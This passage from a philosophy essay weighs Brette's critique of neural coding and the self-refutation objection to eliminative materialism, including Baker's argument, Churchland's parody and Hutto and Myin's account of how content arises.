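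A good explanation for why representations return in theories meant to avoid them is that anyone who explains a system from outside has to describe both the system and its surroundings. To explain how a fielder catches a ball without predicting its flight, researchers had to describe the angle of the ball and relate it to the fielder's running. Once both are described, it is easy to conclude that something in the fielder represents how the angle is changing. Similarly, Bechtel could see both the governor's arms and the engine's speed when he argued that the arms represent the speed.

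As Brette reports, de-Wit and colleagues agreed that scientists often confuse what they can decode with what the brain can. Their solution was to ask what the brain might be able to decode. Brette answers that talk of the brain decoding is still a metaphor. An experimenter can decode an angle from the activity of the cat's cell, but the cat's brain doesn't turn that activity back into an angle. If it did, something else would have to read the result.

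Brette is right to object to the word "decode", but de-Wit and colleagues' point still holds if we say "use" instead. A correspondence can have effects without being inspected, as when a key opens a lock because their shapes correspond. Similarly, later cells can respond to the first cell's activity so that the cat's paw lands on the edge of a shelf. The cat succeeds because the activity corresponds to the edge, even though the cat can't inspect the correspondence. So Brette's argument gives us no reason to think that the animal can't use a correspondence, but it is a reason to test whether it does.

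One of Brette's own examples supports this reply. A cat can turn its eyes towards the source of a click that lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, even though the sound has stopped before its eyes move. The signals at the ears vary a lot with the kind of sound, yet the cat's response depends on where the source was. Brette thinks that theories based only on feedback, like Brooks's and van Gelder's, don't deal properly with such cases.

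Brette doesn't reject representation. He accepts that animals behave as if they represented abstract properties, such as a sound's location, but denies that a cell's firing is a symbol to be read. He suggests that representing is a process, and gives the example of a television comedy in which a witch freezes everyone around her. Their brains stay in the same state, but it seems wrong to say that their experience continues throughout. This suggests that experiencing takes time. It doesn't show that a frozen state has no content, since a map in a drawer has content even when nobody is using it.

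Brette's argument bears mainly on (a) and (b). It is a reason to think that talk of codes can be useful to scientists without being true of the animal. Brette accepts that it helps with some questions, such as how well the eye turns light into nerve signals. Saying that the brain reads its own codes is worse, because it brings back the idea of an observer inside the brain, which makes (c) tempting.

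### Can anyone deny that anything has content?

According to *eliminative materialism*, our everyday picture of how minds work is so badly mistaken that at least some of the states it attributes to people, such as beliefs, don't exist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Eliminative Materialism*). Slagle's *Yes, Eliminative Materialism Is Self‐Defeating* (2020) presents the objection that nobody can argue for this view, or even consider it, without using the categories it rejects.

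The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (not the Baker of *Use and usability*) pressed this objection in *Saving Belief* (1987). Applied to content, the argument runs roughly:

1. Somebody who denies that anything has content asserts that nothing has content.
2. To assert something is to put it forward as true, and only something with content can be true.
3. So if anybody has really asserted that nothing has content, it is false.

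The best-known reply is a parody by Paul Churchland, in which someone who believes that living things contain a vital spirit tells a skeptic, "You deny that there is any vital spirit, but if you were right, you would be dead, and your words would be meaningless noise." This is a bad argument because it assumes the theory of life in dispute. Churchland thought his critics similarly assumed the theory of assertion that he wanted to replace.

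The parody shows that step 2 needs defending. But biologists could explain what it is to be alive without appealing to a vital spirit, and someone who denies all content needs a similar explanation of what it is to claim something, or to be right. Baker argued that we have no idea what that explanation would be. Until we do, we can't say what the person who denies content is asking us to accept.

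This argument is the best reason to think that at least part of the representationalist assumption is true and not just useful. But it establishes less than (a). It shows that what people say has content, and perhaps that what they think does too, but not that any particular brain state does. It also doesn't apply to animals and networks that assert nothing, so someone could accept it and still doubt that a rat has a map in its head. It is irrelevant to (b) and (c).

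Hutto and Myin can easily answer the charge. They think content arises with language and shared practices, so their own claims can be true.

But how did the practices begin? Suppose a group of creatures cry out when they see a leopard, and run when they hear the cry. If a young one cries out at a falling branch, the adults cuff it. At what point does a cry without a leopard become false, and not just a cause of wasted effort?

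If the cuffing is enough to give the cry content, it's unclear why natural selection isn't enough to give a frog's signal content. Selection also works against signals that go wrong, but Hutto and Myin deny that this makes a frog's signal false. If the adults have to understand that the cry *means* a leopard, we have explained content by assuming it. This would be the circular step that Wu didn't identify.

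Hutto and Myin could say that a shared practice differs from selection because its members can care whether a cry was correct even when nothing depends on it. Someone who cries "leopard" at a branch has made a mistake even if everyone benefited from running away. Selection favours whatever worked, whether or not it was correct. So truth could plausibly differ from usefulness in a shared practice. But members who care whether a cry was correct already seem to treat it as a claim about the world.
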